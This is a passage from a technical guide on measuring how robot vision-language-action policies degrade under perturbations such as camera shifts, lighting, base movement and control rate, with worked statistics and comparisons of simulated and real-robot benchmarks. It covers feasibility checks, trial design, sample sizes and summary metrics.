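Replaying recorded commands didn't reliably show whether tasks could still be done when Cui and colleagues changed the control rate. They retimed the commands to suit each new rate, but the replays often failed, even after mild changes. A blind replay can't correct small errors, so its failure doesn't prove that a task is unsolvable. Policies did well at some of the same rates. At 25 commands a second, OpenVLA-OFT lost less than a point on LIBERO-Spatial.

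They replaced the replay with a scripted controller that follows the demonstrated path and reads the arm's true position at every step, so it can correct itself. They also used this controller for conditions that moved the robot's base or raised or lowered the table. A condition passed if the controller succeeded at least 80% as often as it did without the fault. The conditions that passed were 14 of 20 control-rate conditions, 26 of 40 base movements and 10 of 20 changes in table height.

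Cui and colleagues first excluded the 30 cases that had failed the check, then looked at how the policies had done on those episodes. In 29 of the 30 cases, at least one policy reached 30% or more of its nominal success rate, and in 17 cases some policy succeeded more than 85% of the time. By the 30% measure, the task could still be done under 13 of the 14 rejected base movements. In the remaining case, the largest base movement on LIBERO-Goal, four models still had 20 successes in total.

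The controller was responsible for most of the 30 rejections. Of these, 25 came from LIBERO-Goal, where the controller succeeded only 58% to 68% of the time at every level. Every policy in the audit scored at least 91% on LIBERO-Goal at level 1.

Leaving out the rejected cases had also distorted the results. It raised the average retention ratio (success under shift divided by nominal success) by 0.007 to 0.016, with larger increases for the less robust models, and reversed the ranking of π0 and π0.5 on table height. It removed some of the most informative conditions, such as 5 commands a second on LIBERO-Spatial, where OpenVLA-OFT scored 2% and π0.5 scored 32%. Cui and colleagues now count all 210 conditions and publish the check results alongside the scores.

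One genuine success proves that a task is possible, but a checker may fail just because the checker itself is poor. A failed check is therefore worth investigating, but it isn't a good reason to delete the condition.

A policy can also fail a feasible task because of a problem outside the policy. Cui and colleagues delayed the arm's commands by up to 400 milliseconds, which cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. A replay that compensated for the delay completed the task in every condition. They still dropped delay from the score, because an engineer can fix the problem outside the policy by making the software wait until the arm has settled before it requests new actions. Chen and colleagues do count delayed commands. Both choices are defensible, since Cui and colleagues are scoring the policy, while Chen and colleagues are closer to scoring the whole installed system.

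### Checking that the robot can see the goal objects

Moving a camera leaves the physics alone, so the arm can still do the task. The risk is that the bowl or the plate drops out of the picture. Cui and colleagues checked this frame by frame:

1. Play back one human demonstration per task under every direction of camera change.
2. Take every tenth frame and have the simulator label each pixel with the object it belongs to.
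3. Count an object as visible in a frame if it covers at least 15 pixels.
4. Flag the combination of task, condition and direction if any object the goal depends on is visible in fewer than 5% of the frames.

The flagged combinations account for 2,017 of the 40,000 camera-axis episodes, or 5.0%. The exact value of the 5% cut-off makes little difference, because an object tends to be visible either most of the time or almost never. Of the objects that caused a flag, 97% never reached 15 pixels in any frame. The basket in LIBERO-Object caused the most flags.

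The average understates the problem at the highest severity levels. The flagged episodes cluster at levels 3 to 5 for camera position and level 5 for camera twist. These levels hold 8,000 episodes in total, and about a quarter of those would be flagged if every flagged episode fell there. The fifteen-pixel threshold is also lenient, since a patch of about four by four pixels may be too small to recognise.

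Even so, the audit showed that OpenVLA-OFT failed on LIBERO-Goal with the objects in view. With the camera at position level 4, the policy succeeded in only 23% of episodes, and the audit flagged no episodes.

A policy sometimes succeeds when the moved camera can't see an object. Cui and colleagues first took this as a sign of memorised movements, then withdrew the claim because the wrist camera may have seen the object. Memorisation remains a real possibility in LIBERO, though. *LIBERO-VPro* covered part or all of the target object in the images, and six models still succeeded in 81% to 93% of episodes. The paper treats this result as diagnostic, because a high score may come from learned habits rather than sight.

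### When a scene is too dark or a target too well hidden

LIBERO-RIG has no axis for lighting or texture, but the same reasoning applies. A dim lamp or a new tablecloth doesn't stop the arm from doing the task, so the check has to be on what the cameras show. The pixel count has to be changed for this, because the simulator labels a pixel as "bowl" even if the bowl and everything around it are equally black.

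Evaluators can instead compare the object's pixels with those around it. Suppose the bowl has a brightness of 40 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the table has 120, and pixel values fall in proportion to the light. At 34% of the light, the difference shrinks from 80 to about 27, which is still easy to detect. At 5%, the values are 2 and 6. A noiseless simulated image still contains the bowl's outline, but noise of a few units could hide it in a real camera image. At 1%, the values are 0.4 and 1.2, which round to 0 and 1, so the bowl is almost indistinguishable from the table.

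Too much light can also hide an object. If a plate has a brightness of 200 on a table of 180, 50% more light pushes both past the maximum pixel value of 255, and the camera records them as the same white. The harshest level at which the task can still be done may therefore be much closer to normal lighting in one direction, brighter or dimmer, than in the other.

An object can remain visible when its texture closely matches the background in average colour, so a close match isn't enough to excuse a policy's failure. A white plate on a white cloth still has a rim and casts a shadow, and the wrist camera sees it from another angle. A better check would be to train a small program to locate the plate in images of the altered scene, using the simulator's exact positions as labels. If the program's error is within what the task tolerates, the images contain enough information, and a failure counts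 against the policy. If the program fails, the check is inconclusive, because a better program might succeed. To check a task on a real robot, a person can try it while looking only at the robot's camera images.

Existing results are the easiest evidence to obtain that a task can still be done. *RoboSeed* (2026) includes a policy that solved 1,084 of the 1,142 lighting variants in LIBERO-Plus and 1,012 of the 1,076 background textures, with one attempt at each. Most of these scenes are therefore solvable, while the remaining 58 and 64 are undecided. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, the original OpenVLA succeeded in 1.0% of the changed-light episodes on LIBERO-Object, while one variant of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 100%. The tasks could therefore still be done under the changed lighting, so OpenVLA's low score can't be attributed to impossible tasks. But a policy may also have solved a dark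 scene from memory, so it is worth running it with black images as well. If it does equally well, its success isn't evidence that the scene was visible enough.

The way a policy fails is also a clue to whether the task can still be done. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a dim-light episode in which the policy reached the bowl but knocked it down beside the plate. The policy had evidently found the bowl, so the scene can't have been completely dark to it.

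Checks that a scene loads and renders properly are useful, but they don't guarantee that the task can be completed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note this limit in *RoboCasa-Shift*, where they ran 156 such checks on their severity levels before testing any policy. The audit by Chen and colleagues, which found no invalid episodes, likewise confirms only that the episodes ran according to the protocol.

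For the canteen, it makes sense to keep doubtful episodes in the main score and publish a second score without them, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on those episodes.

### Fixing the perturbation values in advance

Before the evaluation, Cui and colleagues recorded every perturbation value in files with checksums that reveal any later change. The files have 107,000 entries, one for each of 500 episodes in 210 perturbed and four nominal conditions. If the camera is twisted up and to the left in episode 12, it is twisted the same way for every policy. Otherwise one policy could be tested on more of the easy directions than another, and part of the difference in their scores would be due to luck.

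Fixed values also prevent designers from adjusting the levels after a favoured policy fails. Sawada and Kasahara apply the same rule. Before running any policy, they pair ten starting states per task with ten settings per axis and level.

Fixed values help only if the rest of the software stays fixed too. Before each run, Cui and colleagues require their test program to reproduce stored results exactly.

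### Changes that should have no effect

If a policy's performance doesn't drop under a perturbation, the policy may be robust, or the perturbation may never have reached it. To guard against the second possibility, Cui and colleagues confirmed that the noise in the robot's reported position entered the data that policies read. Their code for changing the table height stops with an error if the change would have no effect in a scene.

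A policy that doesn't use the perturbed input is a useful control. The model NORA doesn't use the wrist camera, so twisting that camera should not change any outcome. Outcomes were identical across all five levels, but they differed from the nominal run in 30 of 2,000 episodes, with 17 failures becoming successes and 13 successes becoming failures. With noise in the reported position, which NORA doesn't use either, every episode matched the nominal run.

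Cui and colleagues haven't found the cause. They suggest either a systematic difference in the code that applies the perturbation or small numerical differences between runs. The first seems more likely because the five levels agree with each other, and random differences should have shown up between levels as well.

LingBot-VA gave a larger discrepancy. It doesn't take the robot's reported position as input, yet it scored 97.2% on LIBERO-10 with the strongest noise in that position and 95.0% under nominal conditions, a gain of 11 episodes in 500. Cui and colleagues therefore don't interpret differences this small, including the losses of about a point that other models show on their easiest axes.

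## Running the trials in simulation and on real robots

Once the canteen company has fixed its conditions and severity levels, it can start running episodes. If anything besides the lamp differs between the nominal and the dim episodes, the company may blame the lamp for a loss that something else caused. With too few episodes, chance can also produce an apparent loss or hide a real one.

### The same starts, in a mixed order

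Every condition should use the same tasks, the same starting arrangements and, in a simulator, the same random seeds. The seed should also control the policy's randomness, since models such as π0.5 generate their actions from random noise and can respond differently to the same image. An episode under nominal lighting and the matching episode under dim lighting will still diverge once the darker image changes a movement, which is part of what the company wants to measure.

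In trials on a real robot, someone has to put the objects back by hand. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 42 simulated and 18 real tasks, overlays a stored picture of the starting layout on the live camera image as a transparent layer, and the evaluator moves the objects until the two pictures line up. A company that uses this method to test changes in camera angle needs a second, fixed camera, because turning the robot's own camera misaligns the two pictures.

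The order of the trials matters on hardware. If the company runs all its nominal episodes in the morning and all its dim ones in the afternoon, the gripper pads might be greasy and the daylight different by the time the dim episodes start. Any resulting loss of performance would look like an effect of the lamp. Evaluators can reduce this risk by alternating between conditions every few episodes, in an order drawn at random beforehand. When they compare two policies, they can switch after every episode because the room stays the same.

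### A fixed rule for success, and scorers who don't know the policy

The company should write down what counts as a success before the first trial. In *ROBOSNAP*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) count a trial on their real robot as a success only if it reaches the state the instruction describes and the scene is still stable at the end. They stop most trials after 2,000 steps, and they count a trial as a failure if they have to abort it because of unsafe motion or a severe collision.

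If the robot sets a bowl on the rim of the plate and the bowl slides off a second later, the trial could fail under this rule but pass in LIBERO, which doesn't check what happens after the placement. Anyone comparing simulated with real results should apply the same rule to both. It also helps to record aborted trials separately, because stopping short of the plate and hitting the table both count as failures, but only the collision is dangerous.

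The rule should also cover spoiled trials. Evaluators can rerun an episode if something like a loose cable spoils it, but only if they listed that reason in advance. Otherwise they will tend to find reasons to rerun failures but not successes.

People who want a new policy to win may count a doubtful placement as a success or put the bowl back at a slightly easier angle. In RoboDojo, Chen and colleagues record every real trial, have three people score it independently under a double-blind protocol, and average the scores. A small laboratory can get much of the benefit by using a script that loads the policies under code names. The script can't hide a visible test condition, such as a dark room, so a test of degradation depends more on the written rule.

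### How many episodes are enough

Suppose the robot succeeds in 18 of 20 episodes. The measured rate is 90%, but a somewhat better or much worse policy could have produced the same result. The exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every true success rate *p* that the result doesn't make implausible. Its ends solve two equations:

- Lower end: the chance of 18 or more successes in 20 is 2.5%, so 190·p¹⁸(1−p)² + 20·p¹⁹(1−p) + p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.683.
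- Upper end: the chance of 18 or fewer successes is 2.5%, so 1 − 20·p¹⁹(1−p) − p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.988.

The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If the robot succeeds in 16 of 20 episodes in dim light, the interval for that condition is 56% to 94%, so the two results give no good evidence that dim light lowers the success rate.

Ten trials give an even less precise estimate. In *RoboLab*, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks with ten episodes each, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) put the uncertainty for one task at about ±30 points when the success rate is near 50% and ±19 points when it is near 90%, so they compare policies on totals over all the tasks. A symmetric interval doesn't work near the top of the scale, because 90% plus 19 points exceeds 100%. For 9 successes in 10, the exact interval runs from 55% to 99.7%.

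The company also needs to know how many episodes it takes to detect a given loss. Let p₀ be the nominal success rate, p₁ the rate under shift, and p̄ their average. The usual approximation for the number of episodes in each condition is

n = [1.96·√(2·p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₀(1−p₀) + p₁(1−p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% *power*). For a fall from 90% to 80%, the numerator is (0.990 + 0.420)², or 1.99, and the denominator is 0.01. This gives 199 episodes per condition, or about 400 in all.

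| Fall in success rate | Episodes needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 199 |
| 90% to 70% | 62 |
| 90% to 60% | 32 |
| 90% to 50% | 20 |

Halving the loss that the company wants to detect roughly triples the number of episodes needed. The smaller episode counts are less reliable because the approximation is rough for small samples, and an exact test would need a few more episodes.

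The formula assumes that episodes are independent. Twenty attempts from one starting position give less information than one attempt from each of twenty positions, and episodes grouped by task need wider confidence intervals. Using the same starting positions in both conditions can reduce the number of episodes needed, because an unusually hard start then lowers performance in both.

### What each setting is good for

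Simulation can cover far more conditions than trials on real robots. The full set of LIBERO-RIG trials is 107,000 episodes for one policy. If a real trial takes two and a half minutes including the reset, running that many trials on one robot would take about six months without a break.

A simulator's images and physics are only approximations, though. In a dark room, a real camera may lengthen its exposure or amplify the signal, which adds blur or noise. A simulator that only darkens the pixels omits these effects. Real arms also follow commands less precisely than simulated ones. In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) reduced this difference by replaying recorded movements of a real arm in their simulator and adjusting 14 parameters, two for each of the seven joints, until the simulated joint angles stayed close to the recorded ones. They used only three recordings because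 each replay was slow.

Friction between the gripper and an object is harder to simulate accurately. Zhang and colleagues build a simulated scene from a single photograph. Objects within the arm's reach become solid bodies, and the rest of the room becomes a backdrop that the arm can't touch. One photograph shows little about how slippery a bowl is, so a vision-language model roughly estimates the friction and mass from what the object appears to be. These estimates may be good enough for picking up a dry bowl, but they aren't a sound basis for predicting what happens when the bowl is wet.

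Trials on real robots involve real light and friction, which a simulator has to model, but a laboratory can test only a few conditions on hardware. It is sensible to screen many changes in simulation and reserve hardware trials for those that matter most or that the simulator represents badly.

### Making the changes on a real robot

Zhang and colleagues also tested policies under six changes to a real scene, made one at a time. They used ten tasks, such as putting a spoon in a pot and closing a laptop, and ran 30 trials per task in each condition, for a total of 2,100 trials for each way of training the policy π0.5. The table compares a version trained on 30 real demonstrations per task with one trained on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations.

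| Change | How the evaluators made it | Success, real demonstrations only | Success, mixed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 32.7% | 41.7% |
| Moved object | Shifted it about 10 cm in a fixed direction | 16.7% | 33.0% |
| Distractors | Put cubes and fruit on the table | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Lighting | Turned off the room light | 26.3% | 37.3% |
| Table texture | Covered the table with the same cloth each time | 25.7% | 35.0% |
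| Camera | Moved it to a second fixed viewpoint | 13.3% | 31.7% |
| Arm start | Drove the hand to another fixed pose before starting | 5.7% | 23.3% |

All six changes are cheap, and the evaluators can undo each one within minutes. Using the same cloth and the same second viewpoint keeps the condition constant from trial to trial. However, each axis then has only one level, so the result for texture could depend on a single unrepresentative cloth. "Room light off" is also hard to reproduce elsewhere, because the remaining light depends on the windows. Reporting a light meter reading from the tabletop, and the camera's displacement in centimetres and degrees, would let another laboratory repeat the test.

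Two of the changes alter the starting state, so those trials can't begin exactly as the nominal ones do. Evaluators can still match them to the nominal trials by applying the same 10 cm shift to every nominal start. None of the six changes affects friction, object weight or how the arm carries out commands. Leaving these out of hardware tests gives up one of the main advantages of using hardware.

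The low nominal rates limit what the table can show. A policy that succeeds in 32.7% of trials can't lose more than 32.7 points, and this one lost 27 with the new arm start. Zhang and colleagues report an average loss of 13 percentage points for the first policy and 8 for the second, or about 41% and 20% of each policy's nominal rate. Sedlacek and colleagues make the same point about their own tests. When a model already does badly on a task, perturbing it reveals little, so it is better to test on a task that the policy can usually do.

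The second policy's simulated demonstrations included the same six kinds of variation as the test, so its smaller loss of performance doesn't show that it can handle unforeseen conditions either.

### Whether a simulated loss predicts the real one

Screening in simulation works only if the simulator correctly predicts which changes reduce performance. A simulator may accurately predict the nominal success rate, the ranking of policies, or the loss of performance under changed conditions, but accuracy on one doesn't guarantee accuracy on the others. Published comparisons mostly address the first two.

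In RoboLab, Yang and colleagues compared the success rates of four policies in simulation with their ratings in RoboArena, a network of real robots where evaluators compare pairs of policies without knowing which is which. RoboArena converts the outcomes into chess-style Elo ratings. Both methods ranked the policies in the same order (a Spearman rank correlation of 1.00), but the Pearson correlation between the success rates and the Elo ratings was 0.68.

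A simulator that ranked the four policies at random would get the order right about one time in 24. Their simulated success rates also differ a good deal, at 28.0%, 15.5%, 5.0% and 3.4%. The result is decent evidence that RoboLab can tell a strong policy from a weak one under nominal conditions. It doesn't show whether RoboLab can predict how much a real robot's performance drops when conditions change, because Yang and colleagues varied lighting and camera position only in simulation.

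Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5, trained only on real demonstrations, both on the real robot and in the scenes they had built from photographs. Across the ten tasks, real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.887 for π0.5 and 0.849 for the older model π0. The simulation therefore gives a fair idea of which tasks are harder under nominal conditions, but its success rate on a single task can differ considerably from the real one. For example, the robot closed the laptop in 50.0% of real trials and 73.3% of simulated ones. With only ten tasks, the correlation for π0.5 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.58 to 0.97. The comparison did not include the six perturbations.

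Sedlacek and colleagues come closest to testing degradation. They ran three VLA models on seven tasks under five kinds of perturbation, both on a real arm and in a simulated copy of the laboratory, and collected nearly 800 pairs of episodes. They scored progress instead of success. Putting an object in a container, for example, has five stages, each worth a fifth of the score: reaching the object, grasping it, lifting it, bringing it close to the container and getting it inside. Real and simulated progress correlated strongly, both overall and under each perturbation (p < 0.001 in every case). The policies also ranked in largely the same order in simulation as on the real arm.

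However, a high correlation under a perturbation doesn't establish that the simulated loss is right. Suppose a real robot succeeds at three tasks 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, and moving the camera lowers each rate by 20 percentage points. A simulator matches the original rates exactly but lowers each by only 2 points when the camera moves, so it misses nine-tenths of the loss. Its rates with the camera moved still have a correlation of 1 with the real ones, because they are all too high by the same 18 points. Over all six pairs of rates, the correlation is 0.94.

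Sedlacek and colleagues partly answer this, because their data points also lie close to the line where real and simulated progress are equal. In the example, the results for the moved camera would lie 18 points away from that line. If a simulator's results are nearly right both with and without a perturbation, the difference between them must be roughly right too. But 800 pairs spread evenly over 105 combinations of model, task and perturbation come to about eight each, too few to check the loss of performance in any single combination.

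| Comparison | Nominal scores | Ranking of policies | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab (Yang and colleagues) | Weakly, since the real scores are ratings | Yes, for four policies | Not tested |
| REALM (Sedlacek and colleagues) | Progress, not success rate | Largely, including under perturbation | Indirectly |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, over ten tasks | Not tested | Not tested |

A direct test would measure the loss for each task and perturbation in simulation and on real robots, then compare the two sets of losses. Such tests may be rare partly because a difference between two success rates is noisier than either rate. With 30 trials per condition and success rates near 50%, a single measured loss has a standard error of 13 points, larger than many of the losses. Averages over many tasks are less noisy. Zhang and colleagues have already measured six average losses on real robots,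 between about 4 and 27 points, each with a standard error of 3 or 4 points if the trials are independent. Running the same six changes in their simulated scenes would allow the comparison.

Until someone does this, a drop in performance under some condition in simulation is a reason to test that condition on a real robot, but finding no drop is only a weak reason to skip the test.

### A plan for one robot and two days

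Suppose the company has one arm, one policy that succeeds about 90% of the time in the laboratory, and seven working hours on each of two days. At two and a half minutes per trial, it can run 240 trials in ten hours, or 60 in each of four conditions.

1. **Choose the conditions.** Besides the nominal one, the company could test a camera twisted by 5 degrees, strong light from one side, and wet bowls. If the simulator predicts a large loss for the camera and a small one for the light, the trials also check the simulator in both directions. The wet bowls are there because the simulator can't represent them well.

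2. **Prepare the starts.** Pick 60 arrangements of the bowl and plate, photograph each from a fixed camera, and use all 60 in every condition. Run the same arrangements in simulation beforehand and record the predicted losses.

3. **Check that the task is possible.** Have a person steer the arm through the task a few times under each change. In RoboDojo, expert operators completed every real task on which Chen and colleagues tested them, while the best policy succeeded in 12.8% of its trials, so those failures don't reflect impossible tasks.

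4. **Mix the order.** Divide the starts into six blocks of ten, and run three blocks a day. Within each block, go through all four conditions in random order, with ten trials in each. That means about 24 changes of condition. At three minutes each, they take a little over an hour, which leaves more than two and a half hours over the two days for setting up and for repairs.

5. **Undo each change completely.** Give the camera mount two marked stops, and compare its picture with a reference image after every move. Keep separate bowls for the wet trials and dry the gripper pads afterwards, or the next condition will be slippery as well.

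6. **Score from video.** Two people who took no part in the trials apply the written rule independently, and a third settles disagreements. Crop the video where possible so that the camera and lamp are out of view.

7. **Decide in advance what the numbers can support.** With 60 trials per condition, the company has nearly an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 70%, but only about one chance in three of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%. If the wet bowls cause no clear loss, the company can't conclude that they are harmless. If a 10-point loss would matter in the canteen, it should drop two of the changes and spend all 240 trials on the nominal condition and the remaining one. Even then, 120 trials in each fall short of the 199 in the table.

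## Turning results into a degradation curve and summary numbers

The canteen company now has a success rate for every condition it tested. If it plots the rates for one axis against severity, with the nominal rate at severity zero, it gets a *degradation curve*. Nine policies tested on eleven axes produce 99 curves, so evaluators usually summarize each curve with one or two numbers, and their choice of numbers can determine which policy looks best.

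### Six summaries of one curve

The pooled results of LIBERO-RIG are a good worked example. The success rates Cui and colleagues measured, averaged over eight models and all the axes, were 93.2% under nominal conditions and 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at levels 1 to 5. In the table, s₀ is the nominal rate, sᵢ the rate at level i, L the number of levels, and xᵢ the position of level i on the horizontal axis.

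| Measure | Formula | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation | s₀ − sᵢ | 16.5 points at level 3 | How much there was to lose |
| Retention ratio | sᵢ / s₀ | 82.3% at level 3 | Whether the policy was any good to begin with |
| Mean over levels | (s₁ + … + s_L) / L | 72.5% | Where on the scale the loss occurred |
| Normalised area under the curve | Sum of (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) · (sᵢ + sᵢ₋₁) / 2 over all levels, divided by x_L − x₀ | 76.8% with evenly spaced levels | Where on the scale the loss occurred |
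| Worst level | Smallest of s₁ … s_L | 50.9%, at level 5 | Everything milder |
| Tolerance | Harshest level passed before the first failure | Level 2, if a pass means at least 80% | How badly the policy does beyond it |

The retention ratio can stay high even when failures rise sharply. At level 1 the ratio is 98.1%, but the failure rate rose from 6.8% to 8.6%, so the robot failed about a quarter more often. The company should count failures if each one breaks a plate.

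The mean over levels gives the harshest level the same weight as the mildest, although a robot will probably meet mild changes more often. Suppose the company expects nominal conditions 70% of the time, level 1 for 15%, level 2 for 10% and level 3 for 5%. The robot's expected success rate is then 0.70 × 93.2 + 0.15 × 91.4 + 0.10 × 84.5 + 0.05 × 76.7, or about 91%, far above the plain mean of 72.5%.

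The area under the curve depends on how the evaluators space the levels along the horizontal axis. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial with a twisted camera, the area is 77.2% if the five levels are evenly spaced. It is 67.1% if the same results are plotted against degrees, because the last two levels are ten degrees apart and the first two only three. The mean over levels is 70.8%. An area is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluators state the horizontal scale.

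The worst level depends on where the designers ended the scale, and it isn't always the last one. When the control rate changed, OpenVLA-OFT did worst at level 4, where it scored 2.2%. Its mean over the five levels was 57.8%, so a reader who saw only the mean wouldn't know that the arm had almost stopped working at level 4.

Averaging over axes hides even more. At level 4, the axes of LIBERO-RIG ranged from 15.3% for the control rate to about 93% for the mildest axis. The ten axes other than the control rate average about 64%, so the control rate lowers the average at that level. The steep fall between levels 3 and 4 in the pooled curve is therefore partly due to the control rate, whose levels are out of order.

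### When the measures disagree

Degradation and the retention ratio are calculated from the same two success rates, but they can rank policies differently, as they do in Chen and colleagues' overall results for LIBERO-MOR.

| Policy | Nominal success | Success under shift | Degradation | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 45.3 points | 52.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 35.7 points | 62.1% |
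| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 43.9 points | 52.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 39.3 points | 50.2% |

Degradation in points equals the nominal success rate multiplied by the share of successes lost, so a policy with a lower nominal rate has fewer points to lose. UniVLA drops 39.3 points from a nominal 79.0%, while AVA-VLA drops 45.3 points from 95.0%. UniVLA nevertheless loses a larger share of its successes, 49.8% compared with 47.7%.

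The two measures suit different purposes. Degradation gives the number of extra failures per hundred attempts, and a company pays for those failures. The retention ratio is better for comparing how a shift affects policies of unequal skill. The success rate under shift matters more than either measure for choosing between the two policies, and AVA-VLA's is ten percentage points higher.

Any error in the nominal rate also affects the retention ratio. Chen and colleagues divide all of a model's perturbed results by a nominal rate measured over only 200 episodes. With seven fewer nominal successes, UniVLA would have had a slightly higher retention ratio than AVA-VLA.

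CogACT scores one point below AVA-VLA under nominal conditions, a difference of two episodes in 200, but almost nine points above it under shift. Choosing the policy with the higher nominal score would therefore have meant choosing the one that performs worse under shift.

On LIBERO-RIG, absolute and relative losses also rank two policies differently. MolmoAct loses fewer percentage points of success on average than X-VLA (25.0 versus 26.6), but X-VLA keeps a larger share of its original success rate (73% versus 70%).

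### How much change a policy tolerates

Tolerance is the easiest summary to use on site because evaluators can give it in degrees or centimetres. Cui and colleagues calculated it for every model and axis, once with a pass mark of 80% success and once with a pass mark of 90% of the model's own nominal success rate. Each cell below gives the two results in that order.

| Policy | Nominal success | Scene camera twisted | Command frame rotated | Robot base moved |
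|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 15° / 10° | 10° / 5° | 5 cm / 2 cm |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 5° / 5° | 5° / 5° | 2 cm / 1 cm |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 2° / under 2° | 25° or more, both | 10 cm / 5 cm |
| MolmoAct | 84.5% | 2° / 2° | 2° / 5° | 1 cm / 2 cm |
| NORA | 83.8% | under 2°, both | 2° / 2° | 1 cm / 1 cm |

The relative pass mark is stricter for stronger policies. It is 87% success for π0.5 and 76% for MolmoAct. By this mark, π0.5 and MolmoAct tolerate the same rotation of the command frame and the same movement of the base, although π0.5 succeeds more often at those levels. The company should therefore use an absolute mark based on what the canteen can accept. The relative mark is more useful to researchers who want to separate robustness from skill.

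The table also shows strengths and weaknesses that a single score would hide. X-VLA ranks sixth of eight overall, but it tolerates the largest rotation of the command frame in the benchmark. It is a poor choice if cleaners knock the canteen's camera by up to 5 degrees, but it may be the best if the camera is bolted down and the calibration drifts.

Tolerance has two weaknesses. It doesn't show where the limit falls between tested levels, so a policy that passes at 10 degrees and fails at 15 could have its limit anywhere in between. A fraction of a point at the pass mark can also move the result by a whole level. With altered gripper pads and the 80% mark, the rate that decides the result is within 2 points of the mark for eight of the nine models. For the control rate, Cui and colleagues give a range around the usual 20 commands a second, because the rate can be raised or lowered. At the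 80% mark, π0.5 passes at every tested control rate from 10 to 100 commands a second, while OpenVLA-OFT passes only from 20 to 50.

### The shape of the curve

Two degradation curves can have the same average but different shapes, and the policy may need a different fix for each. Chen and colleagues measured only three levels of each perturbation in LIBERO-MOR, but the curves still have clearly different shapes.

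| Shape | Example | Nominal | Mild | Medium | Strong | Mean of the three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline | TBD-VLA, late commands | 95.5% | 65.0% | 55.0% | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| Collapse at a strong level | GR00T-N1.7, shaking camera | 95.0% | 66.0% | 64.0% | 31.5% | 53.8% |
| Failure at the mildest level | OpenVLA-OFT, irrelevant clauses in the instruction | 92.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
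| Flat after a first drop | TBD-VLA, motion blur | 95.5% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 65.5% |

The first two examples have almost the same mean. With late commands, every reduction in the delay should help. With a shaking camera, the policy did about as well at 8 mm of shake as at 2 mm, then lost half its successes at 24 mm. A stiffer bracket that limits the shake to 8 mm would prevent most of that loss. The sharp drop begins somewhere between 8 and 24 mm, so evaluators who find such a curve should test more levels in that range.

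A single irrelevant clause in the instruction made OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA fail almost completely, while the other five models kept roughly 60% to 73% of their nominal success. Testing harsher levels adds no information about the two that failed. Varying the clause itself would be more useful, for instance by moving it from the end of the instruction to the beginning.

The curve's shape depends on the policy as well as the perturbation. Under motion blur, TBD-VLA's curve is flat, while π0.5's success rate fell from 65.0% to 34.5% and then to 0.5%. But TBD-VLA isn't robust in general, since its success rate fell from 68.0% to 39.5% and then to 0.5% as its readings of the robot's own state dropped out more often.

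The first drop in these curves is suspicious. Five of the seven models score at least 17 points below their nominal rate at the mildest level of all 22 perturbations. One of these is JPEG compression at quality 90, which few people would notice in a photograph, yet π0.5 scored 74.5% with it and 97.0% without. π0.5's success rate even rose as more objects were added to the table, from 75.5% with one extra object to 82.0% with three and 93.0% with five. Chen and colleagues don't explain the first drop. Perhaps something besides the perturbations differed between the nominal and perturbed runs, in which case the perturbations didn't cause all of the overall loss of 34 to 45 points.

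Evaluators can check for software faults by adding a level zero, which runs the perturbation code at zero strength. If the result differs from the nominal rate by more than chance would explain, the software is at fault.

### Curves that don't fall steadily

A stronger perturbation sometimes appears to do less harm. Wang and colleagues saw this in RoboCasa-Shift, which uses long household tasks in a simulated kitchen. They first tested GR00T N1.5, another VLA model, on 16 tasks without perturbations and kept the four in which it succeeded in at least 12 of 20 episodes: soaking a pan, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce.

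They then ran 20 episodes of each task in the nominal condition and under four kinds of change at three levels, 1,040 episodes in all. They paired every perturbed episode with a nominal one. For the camera and the robot's base, they drew one random change per episode and made that same change larger at each higher level. The nominal success rate was 73.8%.

| Change | Three levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
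|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Width (σ) of 1, 2 and 4 | 55.0% | 22.5% | 0% |
| Robot base | Typical shift of 2, 5 and 10 cm, with a turn | 66.3% | 58.8% | 47.5% |
| Scene camera | Turned by up to 2°, 6° and 10° | 73.8% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Light | 80%, 60% and 40% of normal | 72.5% | 76.2% | 71.3% |

The success rate fell steadily to zero as blur increased. The policy succeeded more often at level 3 of the camera change than at level 2, and more often at the second light level than in the nominal condition. Each rate comes from 80 episodes, so these reversals amount to only four episodes for the camera and two for the light, which chance could easily produce.

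An average can also combine tasks that behave differently. When the camera turned, pan soaking declined steadily, losing 0, 25 and 35 points at the three levels. The average reversed because the other tasks either recovered somewhat at level 3 or moved in the opposite direction.

Individual episodes can change outcome even when the measured loss is zero. At the first camera level, four episodes that had succeeded now failed and four that had failed now succeeded, so the success rate stayed at 73.8%. At the third light level, ten successes became failures and eight failures became successes, for a net loss of two episodes. A failure that becomes a success isn't evidence that dim light helps, because a slightly different image can send the arm along a slightly different path, and some of those paths happen to work.

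When tasks are chosen by their nominal score, a task can pass the screening through luck. The four tasks had 59 successes in 80 episodes in the screening, exactly the nominal total in the main experiment, so Wang and colleagues may have used the same episodes for both. A nominal score raised by luck would make every loss look too large. The effect seems small here, because the success rate under altered light averages 73.3%, almost the same as the nominal rate.

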